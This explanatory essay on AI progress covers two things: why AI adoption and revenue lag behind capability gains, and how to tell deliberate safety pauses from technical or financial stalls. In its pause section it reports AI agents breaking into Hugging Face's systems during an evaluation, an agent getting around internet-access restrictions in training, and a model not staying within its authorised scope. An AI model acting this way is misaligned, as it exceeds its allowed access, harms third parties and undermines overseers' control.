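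In programming, a large gain in one task may bring only a small gain in results. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Amdahl's law gives one possible explanation. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and coding is 36% of the work behind a release, the whole job gets only about 30% faster, because people still have to decide what to build, test it and find users. Some of the extra activity may also be code that nobody needed, and users have limited time for new software.

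Adoption can be slow even while AI capabilities improve quickly. Businesses have to connect AI to their records, check its work and decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and a better model removes only some of these obstacles. Business spending on AI can also grow much faster than the number of users. Anthropic's filing gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

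AI companies can also use their own models without waiting for others to adopt them. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. If AI speeds up AI research, the speedup could begin while most firms still make little use of AI.

Slow growth in AI use is a warning sign when spending plans depend on faster growth. A flat share of firms reporting profits would matter little if existing customers kept increasing their spending. But if large customers began to cancel contracts or use less AI, the revenue expected to pay for the data centres would be in doubt.

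### Deliberate pauses

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. OpenAI later paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

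In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, and the company announced a wider pause. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Such pauses can look like a stall on a graph of benchmark records. The other evidence should differ:

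| | Deliberate pause | Technical stall | Financial stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes first | An incident or a worrying test result | Smaller gains from each training run | Missed revenue or failed fundraising |
| Training | Stops for some models | Continues | Shrinks for lack of money |
| Chip orders | Mostly continue | Continue at first | Fall |
| Chip rents | Change little | Change little at first | Fall |
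| Afterwards | Scores return to the trend | Scores stay below the trend | Scores recover when funding does |

By these tests, the interruptions of 2026 were deliberate pauses. Specific incidents came before them, and METR independently investigated the Hugging Face attack. Capital expenditure reached a record in the same quarter. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index in November.

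The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is less certain because outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own tests. A company with a disappointing model might prefer to call it too dangerous to release. Independent evaluators could check whether this happened if they had access to the model, the test results and the record of when managers decided to pause. Without that access, the next model's performance is the best evidence.

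A short pause has little direct effect on measured progress. The Epoch index rises 14 points a year, or about half a point in two weeks, which is far less than the usual gap between a record and the trend line. But a pause can also reduce revenue. OpenAI released no new flagship model between early September and 17 November, and its revenue reportedly stopped growing in that period. The delay may have contributed to the stall, though the poor reception of GPT-6.2 suggests it wasn't the only cause.

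Longer or coordinated pauses would be harder to tell from a stall. If every leading company slowed down at once, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September, there would be no unpaused rival to compare them with. Investors might also expect less revenue and cut their spending. Fitzgerald's forecast of about a trillion dollars of capital spending in 2027 explicitly assumes no serious "pacing" of AI. A pause begun for safety reasons could then cause a financial stall, and progress might stay slow after the companies were ready to resume training.
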